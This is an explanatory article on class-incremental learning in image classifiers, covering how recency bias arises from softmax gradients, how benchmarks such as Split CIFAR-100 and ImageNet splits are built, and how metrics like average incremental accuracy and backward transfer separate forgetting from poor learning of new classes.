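# Class-incremental learning benchmarks and what they measure about learning new classes

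## What is class-incremental learning, and how does it differ from ordinary training?

Class-incremental learning is a machine learning problem in which a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, must learn new classes over time. It trains on one group of classes after another, and after each group it must assign inputs to any of the classes seen so far, without being told which group an input came from. Most of the research uses images. In an example from *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), a network first trains on pianos and guitars, later on saxophones and violins, and must then tell all four instruments apart. A class-incremental benchmark splits an existing labelled dataset into groups of classes, presents them to a network in order and measures its accuracy on all the classes so far. Researchers use these benchmarks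 to judge how well a network retains old classes and learns new ones.

According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies with new data tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together. This is expensive, and it only works if the old data still exist. In *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) mention robots with too little storage to keep old data and health applications where the law forbids keeping them. Adding classes from the new data alone would avoid both problems, which is the practical motive for class-incremental learning. Ordinary networks do this badly because of how they train.

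### How a classifier trains

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns an image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). The classifier head is the last layer. It holds a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and it computes one score per class, the logit:

z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. For training, a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

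p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In an example from *3.1 Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a network outputs logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog when given a photograph. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

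Training also needs a measure of error. The usual one is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. If the photograph shows a chicken the loss is 0.37, and if it shows a dog the loss is 2.30. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_c, where c is the right class. The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is p_k, and the second term takes off 1 for the right class and nothing for the others. So

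∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. Training moves the weights a small way against this gradient. The right class's logit therefore rises in proportion to 1 − p_k, and every other logit falls in proportion to the probability it held. For the chicken photograph the gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), which lowers cat and dog and raises chicken.

Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step many times, each time on a small random batch of images instead of the whole dataset. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *9.2 Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a standard training run on ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes 450,000 updates with batches of 256, and using the full dataset for each of those updates would take 5,000 times as much computation.

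### What shuffling guarantees

Ordinary training is i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") training, in which every batch is a random draw from the whole dataset. In practice, the software shuffles the dataset at the start of each pass and cuts it into batches. The gradient on a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on the full training set, meaning its errors average out to zero, and its variance shrinks as the batch grows. So, on average, each step moves in a direction that reduces the loss over all the classes together.

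Averaged over the dataset, the gradient for the constant b_k equals the average probability that the network gives to class k minus the share of images that belong to class k. With 100 equally common classes, the two balance when the network gives class k an average probability of 1%. Above that, training lowers the class's score, and below it, training raises the score. These corrections are steady because a random batch of 256 images contains at least one image of any given class about nine times in ten.

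### What changes when classes arrive in groups

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, formally define the incremental setting as a sequence of tasks that share no classes. During task b, the network can access only that task's images, and afterward it is tested on every class from tasks 1 to b. Some versions let a method store a few old images, called exemplars. The simplest approach is fine-tuning, which continues training with the ordinary loss on each new task.

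Within a task the batches are still random, so the guarantee still holds, but only for the loss on the current task. Van de Ven and colleagues similarly point out that stochastic gradient descent and its variants were designed for data that do not change and typically come with no guarantees on changing data, yet most work in the field uses them by default.

When training moves to new classes, an old class's share of the images is zero. The average gradient on its logit is therefore its average predicted probability, which is always positive, so every step lowers the logit. The gradient would vanish only if that probability reached zero. Because the probabilities sum to one, the gradients over all classes sum to zero, so the new logits together gain as much as the old ones lose.

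Suppose that cat and chicken are old classes and the new training data contains only dog photographs. If we apply the gradient directly to the logits above (1.0, 2.2 and 0.3) with a step size of one, they become 0.79, 1.51 and 1.20 after one step. After two steps they are 0.57, 1.06 and 1.87, so dog now has the highest logit. The gradient lowers the cat and chicken logits by less as their probabilities shrink, but it never raises them.

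Training on dog photographs should raise their dog scores and lower their cat scores, but it also changes the scores of cat photographs, because the same weights score every image. The gradient for the weight vector w_k is (p_k − y_k) φ(x), so each dog photograph subtracts a little of its feature vector from the cat weights. It also lowers the cat constant, which applies to all images. Cat and dog photographs share features, and in many networks the features are never negative, so any two feature vectors overlap at least a little. Cat photographs therefore get lower cat scores and higher dog scores, and after enough steps the network labels cats as dogs. This is recency bias, the tendency to assign inputs to the classes trained on last.

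In *SS-IL* (2020), Ahn, Kwak and colleagues identified this gradient as the root cause of the bias and showed its effect on ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 100 classes. The method they tested kept 10,000 old images in memory and penalised changes to the old outputs, but after the tenth task it still assigned most images of earlier classes to classes from the latest task. The stored images push the old logits back up, but there were too few of them, about eleven for each old class against nearly 1,300 for each new one. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) gives the same diagnosis for training in which the model sees each new image only once.

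If the diagnosis is right, blocking the push should remove the bias, and several groups have tried it. Masana and colleagues found that, without exemplars, fine-tuning with a loss over only the current task's classes led to much less forgetting than fine-tuning with a loss over all classes so far. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports that freezing the head weights of absent classes removes much of the bias. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists the narrower loss among the field's standard remedies, under the name "labels trick". *SPARS* (2026) notes that the bias can also favour old classes, though it more often favours new ones.

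### Classes that never meet

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the narrower loss, which covers only the ten current classes, does not change if all ten logits rise or fall by the same amount. Training therefore teaches the network to rank the classes within a task but does not control how high one task's scores are relative to another's. This is a drawback because the network compares scores across tasks at test time.

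The network may also lack the features it needs to separate classes from different tasks, in which case putting the scores on a common scale would not be enough. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with coloured shapes. In each of two tasks, colour is enough to separate the two classes. Telling all four classes apart also requires shape, which neither task required the network to learn. Masana and colleagues count this confusion between tasks among the causes of forgetting. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) argues that it is not forgetting, since the network never had the ability. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a method that perfectly preserved every old skill would still fail to tell all four classes apart.

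Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured how much accuracy a method gains from comparing classes across tasks. They trained two versions of the same method on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks. Both versions trained on stored old images along with the new ones, then readjusted the head on a balanced set of exemplars. They differed only in the loss for the feature extractor, which compared all classes so far in the first version and only classes within the same task in the second. With 20 stored images per class, the first version reached 40.6% accuracy and the second 34.8%. At the largest memory tried, they reached 66.8% and 56.6%. With five images per class, the first version had no advantage (19.1% against 20.1%, within the noise), presumably because so few old images offer little to compare with.

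### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Forgetting is the fall in a network's accuracy on earlier tasks after it learns later ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when it is rapid and drastic. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task might cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involve adding one, then sums that involve adding two. After a single round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly. The same network can learn both sets when the examples are mixed, so, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

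Stability is a network's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn new material at a given point in its training. The two conflict because a network stores everything in one set of weights, so changing the weights to learn something new disturbs what they already store. This conflict is called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, observe that researchers had mostly studied the two extremes of this dilemma as separate fields. These extremes are catastrophic forgetting and entrenchment, where the items a network learns first keep an advantage and later items are learned poorly. In one mechanism they describe for entrenchment in older networks, a unit whose output is close to 0 or 1 passes back almost none of its error, so the weights behind it hardly change even when the output is completely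 wrong. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the derivative that scales the error removed the advantage of early items in their simulations.

Current experiments still show both extremes, forgetting old classes and learning new ones poorly. *CL3DOD* (2026) tests object detection in three-dimensional road scenes, with accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. Plain fine-tuning lost 38.1 points on the old classes after the second task. Freezing the old network and adding new parts to it largely preserved accuracy on the old classes but reached only 22.0 on the new ones, compared with 68.8 for the paper's own method. An average can hide this contrast, because a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same mean as one with the reverse scores. The field therefore has separate metrics for retaining old classes and learning new ones.

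Low plasticity can have different causes. The frozen detector had low plasticity by design, and unfreezing its weights would undo this. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn as training goes on, measured against a freshly initialised network, and it can happen even when all the weights are trainable.

### Three ways to set the same test

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes class-incremental learning from task-incremental and domain-incremental learning. All three can use the same images in the same order, but they differ in what the network receives at test time and what it has to return.

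The standard illustration is Split MNIST. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and the split version presents them as five tasks of two digits each, say 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Take a test image of a 2:

- In task-incremental learning the network receives the image along with the information that it belongs to the pair 2 and 3. It has to choose between those two.
- In domain-incremental learning it receives only the image, but the possible answers are the same for every pair, for instance even or odd.
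- In class-incremental learning it receives only the image and has to pick one digit out of ten.

Learning the piano and then the violin is task-incremental, because the player always knows which instrument they are playing. Learning to drive in different kinds of weather is domain-incremental. Learning to recognize cats and dogs, then cows and horses, and then having to tell a cat from a cow is class-incremental. Forgetting is trivial to avoid in the task-incremental case, because one can train a separate network for each task and pick the right one at test time. The challenge there is to do better than separate networks by sharing what the tasks have in common.

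### The 2022 comparison

To find out how much the choice of scenario matters, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias tested a dozen methods on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, running each method in every scenario it could handle. Split CIFAR-100 divides the 100 classes at random into ten tasks of ten, with 500 training images per class. The methods trained on each task for 5,000 updates with batches of 256. Joint training, the upper reference, also used 50,000 updates in total but drew each batch from all ten tasks. The figures are final test accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs.

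| Method on Split CIFAR-100 | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 46.8 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

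The 7.7% in the top right corner can be explained by a network that always answers with one of the last ten classes. Such a network gets every image from the other ninety wrong, so its score is one tenth of its accuracy on the last ten and cannot exceed 10%. A score of 7.7% then corresponds to about 77% on those ten classes, and small separate networks achieved 76.8% on ten-way tasks in the same experiment. The same explanation fits Split MNIST, where plain sequential training scored 19.9% and a network that answers only with the last two of ten digits can reach at most 20%. So the network had learned its newest classes about as well as a network dedicated to them would have, but it also assigned practically everything else to them.

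When the task is given, the same procedure scores 61.4%. Part of the 54-point difference probably reflects knowledge that survives in the network but is hidden by recency bias. The training also differed, however. In the task-incremental runs, each task had its own output layer and only the current one was active, so training on new classes could not lower the logits of old ones. The class-incremental runs had a single layer with all 100 outputs active throughout.

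Accuracy also drops under joint training, from 78.8% to 49.8%, even though nothing has been forgotten. Choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues warn that accuracy in class-incremental learning falls partly because the problem grows, and that the usual measure of forgetting mixes this effect with forgetting itself.

Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight was for the earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. With the task given, it comes within three points of joint training. Without it, the method scores 8.2%, hardly better than doing nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that such penalties fail because they offer no way to compare classes that never appear together. For example, protecting the boundary between 0 and 1 while learning the one between 2 and 3 does nothing to separate 1 from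 2. Learning without forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights, does better but reaches only half the joint score.

The methods that do well all supply the missing comparison between old and new classes. Replay mixes stored old images into the training batches. It reached 37.6%, but it stored a fifth of the training data. The generative classifier trains a separate model of what each class looks like and compares how well the models fit an image at test time, choosing the class with the best fit. It has no shared head in which new classes could lower the scores of old ones, and it came closest to joint training, at 46.8%.

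The design limits what these numbers can show about learning, because most of the feature extractor could neither forget nor improve during the ten tasks. The team pre-trained the network's five convolutional layers, which extract the visual features, and then froze them. The pre-training used CIFAR-10, a dataset of similar images with different classes. Only two further layers and the output layer trained on CIFAR-100. Freezing gave similar or better results for every method, so it was a sensible choice for ranking them.

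A more recent experiment trains the entire network from scratch and examines the features directly. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, divided CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet into four random chunks, each with images of all the classes. No class is ever absent, so the push on absent logits cannot arise. After each chunk they froze the feature extractor and trained a fresh linear classifier on its features with all the data, which takes the old head out of the measurement. They then compared three ways of training:

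- A single network trained on one chunk after another had the worst features.
- An ensemble that kept a copy of the feature extractor from every stage, and so could not forget, did clearly better.
- A network that trained at each stage on all the data so far, starting from its previous weights, did better still.

Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the last two to co-observation, the benefit of having data together during training. They reach this conclusion by elimination. Forgetting cannot explain the gap because the ensemble loses nothing, and loss of plasticity is an unlikely explanation because the better network went through the same repeated training. They acknowledge that they cannot perfectly separate the effect from everything else that happens in sequential training.

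With about 15% of the old images in storage, replay matched the ensemble. With 30%, it closed half of the remaining gap, which protection against forgetting alone should not be able to do. Distillation methods, which include learning without forgetting, only matched the ensemble. Hess and colleagues do not argue that missing co-observation generally matters as much as forgetting, and they expect forgetting to matter more when a network starts from large-scale pre-training and changes little afterwards.

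## How is a class-incremental benchmark built?

Most class-incremental benchmarks follow a procedure that Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, proposed because the field had no agreed one. The experimenter:

1. chooses a dataset with many classes and keeps its usual division into training and test images;
2. puts the classes into a random order, the same for every method in the comparison;
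3. cuts that order into groups, which become the tasks;
4. trains the network on one group after another, each time starting from the previous weights and without the earlier groups' training images, except for any stored exemplars;
5. measures accuracy after each group on the test images of all classes so far.

Splitting CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes gives the network 5,000 new training images per task. The dataset has 100 test images per class, so the test set grows from 1,000 images after the first task to 10,000 after the last, and the accuracy of random guessing falls from 10% to 1%.

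Rebuffi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into groups of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes and ran each version with ten different class orders. From ImageNet they made a small version with 100 classes in groups of ten and a full one with 1,000 classes in groups of 100. On CIFAR-100, their adaptation of learning without forgetting, which stores no images, had an average accuracy over the steps of 64.5% with groups of 50 classes and 11.7% with groups of two. Their own method, iCaRL, fell from 68.6% to 57.0%.

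They also set three requirements for a method. It must learn from a stream in which classes appear at different times, it must provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far at any time, and its memory and computation must stay bounded or grow very slowly. The last requirement rules out the trivial solution of storing all the data and retraining on it.

The procedure has since settled into conventions, which Zhou and colleagues describe. Researchers mostly use CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (the full 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-100 (a subset of 100), and they shuffle the classes with a standard random number generator set to the seed 1993, so everyone gets the same class order. Two recent papers on pre-trained networks, *Mixture of Noise for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) and *MILES* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), still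 use this seed. The shared order makes papers easier to compare but ties their main results to one arrangement of the classes. Jiang, Shi and colleagues tested five more seeds on one of their datasets as a check.

### Equal tasks or a large first one

Two layouts are widely used. One gives every task the same number of classes, and the other puts half of all the classes in the first task and divides the rest equally among the later ones. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental Learning with Rectified Feature-Graph Preservation*, credit the second layout to Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*.

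Zhou and colleagues write the layouts as "Base-m Inc-n", where m is the number of classes in a large first task, or zero if there is none, and n is the number in each remaining task. On CIFAR-100, B50 Inc10 means one task of 50 classes followed by five tasks of ten, and B0 Inc10 means ten tasks of ten. On ImageNet-1K, a first task with half the classes has 500, so the layout starts with B500.

The step count in a benchmark's name does not always equal the number of training rounds. *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim and Han, 2023) lists three common layouts for ImageNet-1K. "B0-10step" has ten rounds of 100 classes each, while "B500-10step" has eleven, starting with one round of 500 classes followed by ten of 50.

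The half-first layout rewards keeping old classes. At the end of B50 Inc10, half the test images come from the first task and only a tenth from the last. Suppose a network reaches 80% on its first task, keeps that accuracy and never learns another class. Its accuracy over all classes seen so far would fall to 40% by the last step, but its average over the six steps would still be 56%. In B0 Inc10, the same behaviour would give a final accuracy of 8% and an average of 23%. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that the half-first layout requires more stability.

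Kim and Han argue that starting with 500 classes is also the harder layout for plasticity, the ability to learn new classes. The network already extracts reasonable features for the new classes, so training puts little pressure on it to learn other features. This is a problem because the same layout lowers the score least when a network fails to learn the new classes.

The task layout can change which method scores highest. Lei and colleagues ran several methods on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars. With ten equal tasks, iCaRL finished at 43.1% and the method of Hou and colleagues at 39.9%. When the first task had 50 classes, Hou's method led with 54.5% to iCaRL's 52.4%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same change cut iCaRL's lead from 21 points to less than one. Lei and colleagues attribute this to Hou's method relying on a well-trained feature extractor, which is hard to get from a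 first task of ten classes. Rebuffi and colleagues had seen a related effect when they froze the feature extractor after the first group of classes. This did worse than Learning without Forgetting on CIFAR-100 but better on the full ImageNet, where the first group had 100 classes and well over 100,000 images.

### Exemplars and the imbalance they leave

A benchmark can limit the number of stored exemplars in two ways. It can allow a constant number per class, so that storage grows with the number of classes, or it can fix the total, so that each class's share shrinks as new classes arrive. Rebuffi and colleagues fixed the total at 2,000 images for CIFAR-100 (4% of the training set) and 20,000 for the full ImageNet (about 1.6%). On CIFAR-100, each class therefore keeps 2,000/t images after t classes have been seen.

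When the total number of stored images is fixed, a method must be able to discard images without looking at the old data again. iCaRL does this with a procedure called herding. It chooses a class's exemplars one at a time, each time adding the image that brings the average feature vector of the chosen images closest to the average over the whole class. This ranks the exemplars so that any number from the top of the list is a fair summary of the class, and iCaRL frees space by deleting from the bottom.

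When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks with 20 exemplars kept per class, the training data for the last task contains 1,800 images from the 90 old classes and 5,000 from the ten new ones. Each new class therefore has 25 times as many images as each old class (500 versus 20). The next table compares this with a fixed total of 2,000 exemplars.

| Task | Old classes | Old images at 20 per class | New to old, per class | Old images at a fixed 2,000 | New to old, per class |
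|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 25 to 1 | 2,000 (200 per class) | 2.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 to 1 | 2,000 (40 per class) | 12.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,800 | 25 to 1 | 1,980 (22 per class) | 23 to 1 |

The two rules end up in nearly the same place, but the fixed total is much gentler early on.

The imbalance matters because training pulls the network's average probability for each class towards that class's share of the images. In the last task with 20 exemplars per class, the ten new classes make up 74% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network that fits the training proportions will therefore favour the new classes at test time, which is a milder form of recency bias. Training also corrects errors on old classes irregularly, because a random batch of 128 images contains about nine images of each new class, while any particular old class appears in only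 about three batches out of ten.

Even so, keeping a small store of old examples improves accuracy considerably. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues on CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, plain fine-tuning ended at 9.1% accuracy. Adding 2,000 exemplars to the training data raised this to 41.0%, and iCaRL, which also penalises changes to the old outputs, reached 49.5%.

A method can store networks as well as images. DER, short for dynamically expandable representation, freezes its feature extractor after each task and adds a new one, so after ten tasks it holds ten networks. This conflicts with the original requirement that memory should hardly grow. In the same comparison, DER beat iCaRL by 9.1 points. Zhou and colleagues then calculated how much memory the extra networks use. The standard network for CIFAR-100 has 463,504 weights of four bytes each, and an image takes 3,072 bytes,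 so one network takes up as much space as 603 images. When iCaRL had the same total memory as DER and used it to store more exemplars, 7,431 in all, the gap shrank to 1.7 points, so most of DER's apparent advantage came from its extra storage.

### The output layer, training time and task boundaries

The classifier head can grow as classes arrive or have its full size from the start. iCaRL's head has one output per class seen so far, so the total number of classes need not be known in advance. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias kept all 100 outputs active throughout. Training with a full-size head pushes down the logits of classes that have not arrived yet, and later training has to reverse this when they appear. A growing head avoids the problem because it has no outputs for those classes yet.

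Training time varies widely between papers. On CIFAR-100, Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 70 epochs (passes over the data) per task, and Zhou and colleagues for 170. In the standard benchmark, which researchers call the offline version, the network completes a full training run on each task's shuffled data, with a learning rate that starts high and drops in stages. In the online version, the network processes each batch once and then discards it. For a CIFAR-100 task of 5,000 images and batches of 128, one pass takes about 40 updates, and 170 passes take more than 6,600.

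The number of training updates affects what the benchmark can detect. A network that has become slower at learning may still reach its usual accuracy in 6,600 updates, so its offline score would look normal. With 40 updates, the slowness would show, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of batch size, learning rate and the method's use of exemplars.

The experimenter must also decide whether to tell the method when one task ends and the next begins. In the standard version, the experimenter does, but never reveals which task a test image belongs to. Many methods depend on this information about task boundaries. iCaRL records the old network's outputs just before it trains on new classes and selects exemplars just afterwards. At the end of each task, the method in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates its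 estimate of which weights matter. The method in *MILES* adds a new module at the start of each task. Without marked boundaries, these methods would have to detect task changes themselves.

Finally, the methods should start with similar accuracy on the first task, since higher accuracy there tends to go with less forgetting later. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave all the methods that use the same kind of network the same training recipe and data augmentation. Otherwise, a method could appear to forget less only because it had a better training recipe.

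### Starting weights and the datasets of 2025 and 2026

In the original benchmarks, models start from random weights. Much recent work instead starts from a vision transformer, a type of image network, with about 86 million weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, an image collection much larger than ImageNet-1K. Researchers usually freeze most of these weights and train a small number of added ones on each task.

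Methods that start from pre-trained networks score much higher than methods trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the best of the methods that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch finished at 58.7%. L2P, which trains small prompt vectors on top of a pre-trained transformer, finished at 83.4% and stored no images. Zhou and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair because the pre-trained features do not have to be learned incrementally. Plain fine-tuning ended at 9.1% from random weights but reached 79.1% from pre-trained weights in experiments by Zheng and colleagues. The networks and training settings also differed, so pre-training probably does not account for the whole gap.

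Pre-training also makes the old datasets unsuitable. A network already trained on ImageNet-21K has little left to learn from ImageNet-1K, and Zhou and colleagues call incremental training on ImageNet-1K meaningless in that case. Researchers have therefore turned to datasets whose images look different from the pre-training images. The table lists the six in *MILES*. The last column gives the pre-trained network's accuracy after joint training on all classes.

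| Dataset | Images of | Classes | Training images | Test images | Training images per class | Joint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | everyday things, 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 92.9 |
| CUB-200 | bird species | 200 | 9,430 | 2,358 | 47 | 93.5 |
| OmniBenchmark | objects from many domains | 300 | 89,697 | 5,985 | 299 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-A | objects that ImageNet models often get wrong | 200 | 5,960 | 1,515 | 30 | 54.7 |
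| ImageNet-R | objects in art, cartoons and other renderings | 200 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 120 | 84.5 |
| Food-101 | dishes | 101 | 75,750 | 25,250 | 750 | 92.3 |

Zheng and colleagues also use DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six visual styles, and split it into five tasks of 69 classes each. ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images.

The classes in these datasets are usually split equally among tasks. Jiang, Lin and colleagues use 10 or 50 tasks, and Jiang, Shi and colleagues use 5, 10, 20 or 50. Most newer methods store no images. When *MILES* compares its method with ones that do, it allows them 20 images per class, or two on ImageNet-A, which has only about 30 training images per class.

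When a small dataset is split into many tasks, each task gets very little training. ImageNet-A split into 50 tasks has about 120 training images per task, which is less than one batch of 128. The 20 epochs in *MILES* therefore give about 20 updates per task, versus 5,000 in the 2022 comparison of the three scenarios. A high score after so little training mostly reflects how well the pre-trained features already suited the new classes.

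The classes in a benchmark may not be new to a pre-trained network. Jiang, Lin and colleagues point out that none of their six datasets is part of the pre-training data. This is true of the images, but the 200 classes of ImageNet-R come from ImageNet, and only the style of the pictures is different. Jiang, Shi and colleagues also test a version of the transformer trained further on ImageNet-1K. That network had already learned to recognise every class in ImageNet-R before the first task, so on this dataset the benchmark measures how well the network adapts to a new style more than how well it learns new classes. CUB-200 and Food-101 are better tests of learning new classes, though a large pre-training collection will contain many pictures of birds and food.

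The dataset and the number of tasks do not fully specify the test. On ImageNet-R in ten tasks, with the same pre-trained transformer and no stored images, L2P's final accuracy was 71.3% in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues and 59.8% in those of Jiang, Shi and colleagues. The two groups used different random seeds and training settings. This 11.5-point gap is larger than most improvements that new papers report, so it is safest to compare scores within one paper.

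### Classes that return and blurred boundaries

Rebuffi and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a child who learns about many new animals at the zoo without forgetting the pet at home. The child sees the pet again after the visit, but in the strict benchmark old classes return only as exemplars.

In what Zhou and colleagues call blurry class-incremental learning, classes can appear in more than one task. If 450 images of each CIFAR-100 class go into that class's own task and the other 50 are spread over the remaining nine, the last task contains 4,500 images of its own classes and 500 of older ones, or between five and six per old class. This is fewer than a memory of 20 exemplars per class would provide, but the images are new each time and need no storage. Because old classes still appear in the training data, training sometimes raises their logits as well as lowering them.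 Zhou and colleagues note that revisiting old classes makes the problem easier. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* uses streams of this kind, and the experiment by Hess and colleagues, in which every chunk of data contains every class, is the extreme case.

Blurring makes learning harder to measure. In the example, the network has already seen 50 images of a tenth-task class when the tenth task starts, but it has seen no images of a first-task class when the first task starts. Accuracy on the newest task then reflects both what the network has just learned and what it learned earlier. In the strict version, every class is either entirely new or entirely old, which is artificial but makes it possible to tell when the network learned something.

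Other variants change the number of training images per class. In few-shot class-incremental learning, each new class comes with very few examples, such as five. In the long-tailed version, some classes have many images and others hardly any. Both are closer to practice than CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images for every class. Zhou and colleagues give the example of rare birds, for which large numbers of photographs may not exist.

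Zhou and colleagues list other differences between real streams and the benchmark as open problems. In a real stream, the appearance of an old class can change over time, labels can be missing or become more detailed, some inputs may belong to no class the network has ever seen, and data may arrive faster than the network can train on them. The strict benchmark is harder than a real stream in one respect, since old classes disappear completely, but easier in most others, because the images are labelled and evenly divided among the classes and, in the offline version, the next task starts only after training has finished.

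## Which numbers separate keeping old classes from learning new ones?

After each task, the experimenter tests the network on every task so far and records the results in an accuracy matrix. The entry a_{k,j} is the accuracy on the test images of task j after training through task k. Row k contains the accuracies measured after task k, column j shows how accuracy on task j changes as training continues, and the diagonal entry a_{k,k} is the accuracy on task k right after the network has trained on it. Nearly all the standard metrics are averages or differences of these entries.

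Take two invented systems that each learn three tasks of equal size:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, after task 1 | 0.90 | | | 0.90 |
| System A, after task 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | | 0.725 |
| System A, after task 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| System B, after task 1 | 0.90 | | | 0.90 |
| System B, after task 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | | 0.65 |
| System B, after task 3 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

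System A learns each new task well and then forgets much of it, while System B keeps most of what it learns but learns the second and third tasks poorly.

### Averages over the matrix

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, where T is the number of tasks:

A_T = (1/T) Σ_j a_{T,j}

Both systems end at 0.60. This is the right number for someone who will only use the finished network, but it doesn't distinguish errors on old classes that the network has forgotten from errors on classes that it never learned well.

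Average incremental accuracy takes the same mean after every task, not only the last, and averages the results:

A_avg = (1/T) Σ_k A_k, with A_k = (1/k) Σ_{j≤k} a_{k,j}

System A scores 0.742 and System B 0.717. The whole difference comes from the second step, where System A's lead on task 2 (0.85 against 0.50) outweighs its deficit on task 1 (0.60 against 0.80). The metric is higher for networks that are accurate throughout the sequence, but it weights the tasks unevenly. Each entry a_{k,j} has weight 1/(kT), and an early task appears in more rows than a late one. With ten tasks, the first carries 29% of the total weight and the last carries 1%. A network that scored 0% instead of 80% on the tenth task would lose only 0.8 percentage points on this metric.

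The mean accuracy over tasks equals the accuracy over all test images when every task has the same number of test images, but the two differ when the first task is larger. The network in the earlier example keeps its 80% accuracy on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and learns nothing afterwards. Its final accuracy is 40% over all test images but 13% if each of the six tasks counts equally. Papers differ in which of the two they report. *PICE* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averages over tasks, although one of the seven tasks in its tissue dataset has four classes and the others have two.

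### Backward transfer, new-task accuracy and how they add up

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a metric for what happens to a task after the network has learned it. Backward transfer compares the accuracy at the end with the accuracy straight after training:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} (a_{T,j} − a_{j,j})

Negative backward transfer means that the network forgot, and positive backward transfer means that later tasks improved its accuracy on earlier ones. System A lost 0.45 on task 1 and 0.30 on task 2, so its backward transfer is −0.375. System B lost 0.18 and 0.02, which gives −0.10. The metric's weakness is that a network that never learned the earlier tasks can also score zero, because it has no accuracy to lose.

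New-task accuracy is the mean of the diagonal:

N = (1/T) Σ_k a_{k,k}

This measure is 0.85 for System A and 0.67 for System B. It reflects how well a system learns new classes, but not what happens to them afterwards. Zhu and colleagues tested methods on a dataset of eight kinds of skin lesion, split into four tasks of two. After the last task, EASE, a method that adds a small trainable module for each task, reached 76.3% on the newest two classes, compared with 73.3% for Zhu and colleagues' own method. But on the earlier tasks, EASE averaged 33.8% and their method 64.3%.

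Final accuracy, new-task accuracy and backward transfer are tied together by simple arithmetic. The final accuracy on a task is the accuracy straight after training plus whatever change came later, so

Σ_j a_{T,j} = Σ_j a_{j,j} + Σ_j (a_{T,j} − a_{j,j})

The last task has had no time to change, so its term in the final sum is zero. The other T − 1 terms add up to (T − 1) × BWT. Dividing everything by T gives

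A_T = N + ((T−1)/T) × BWT

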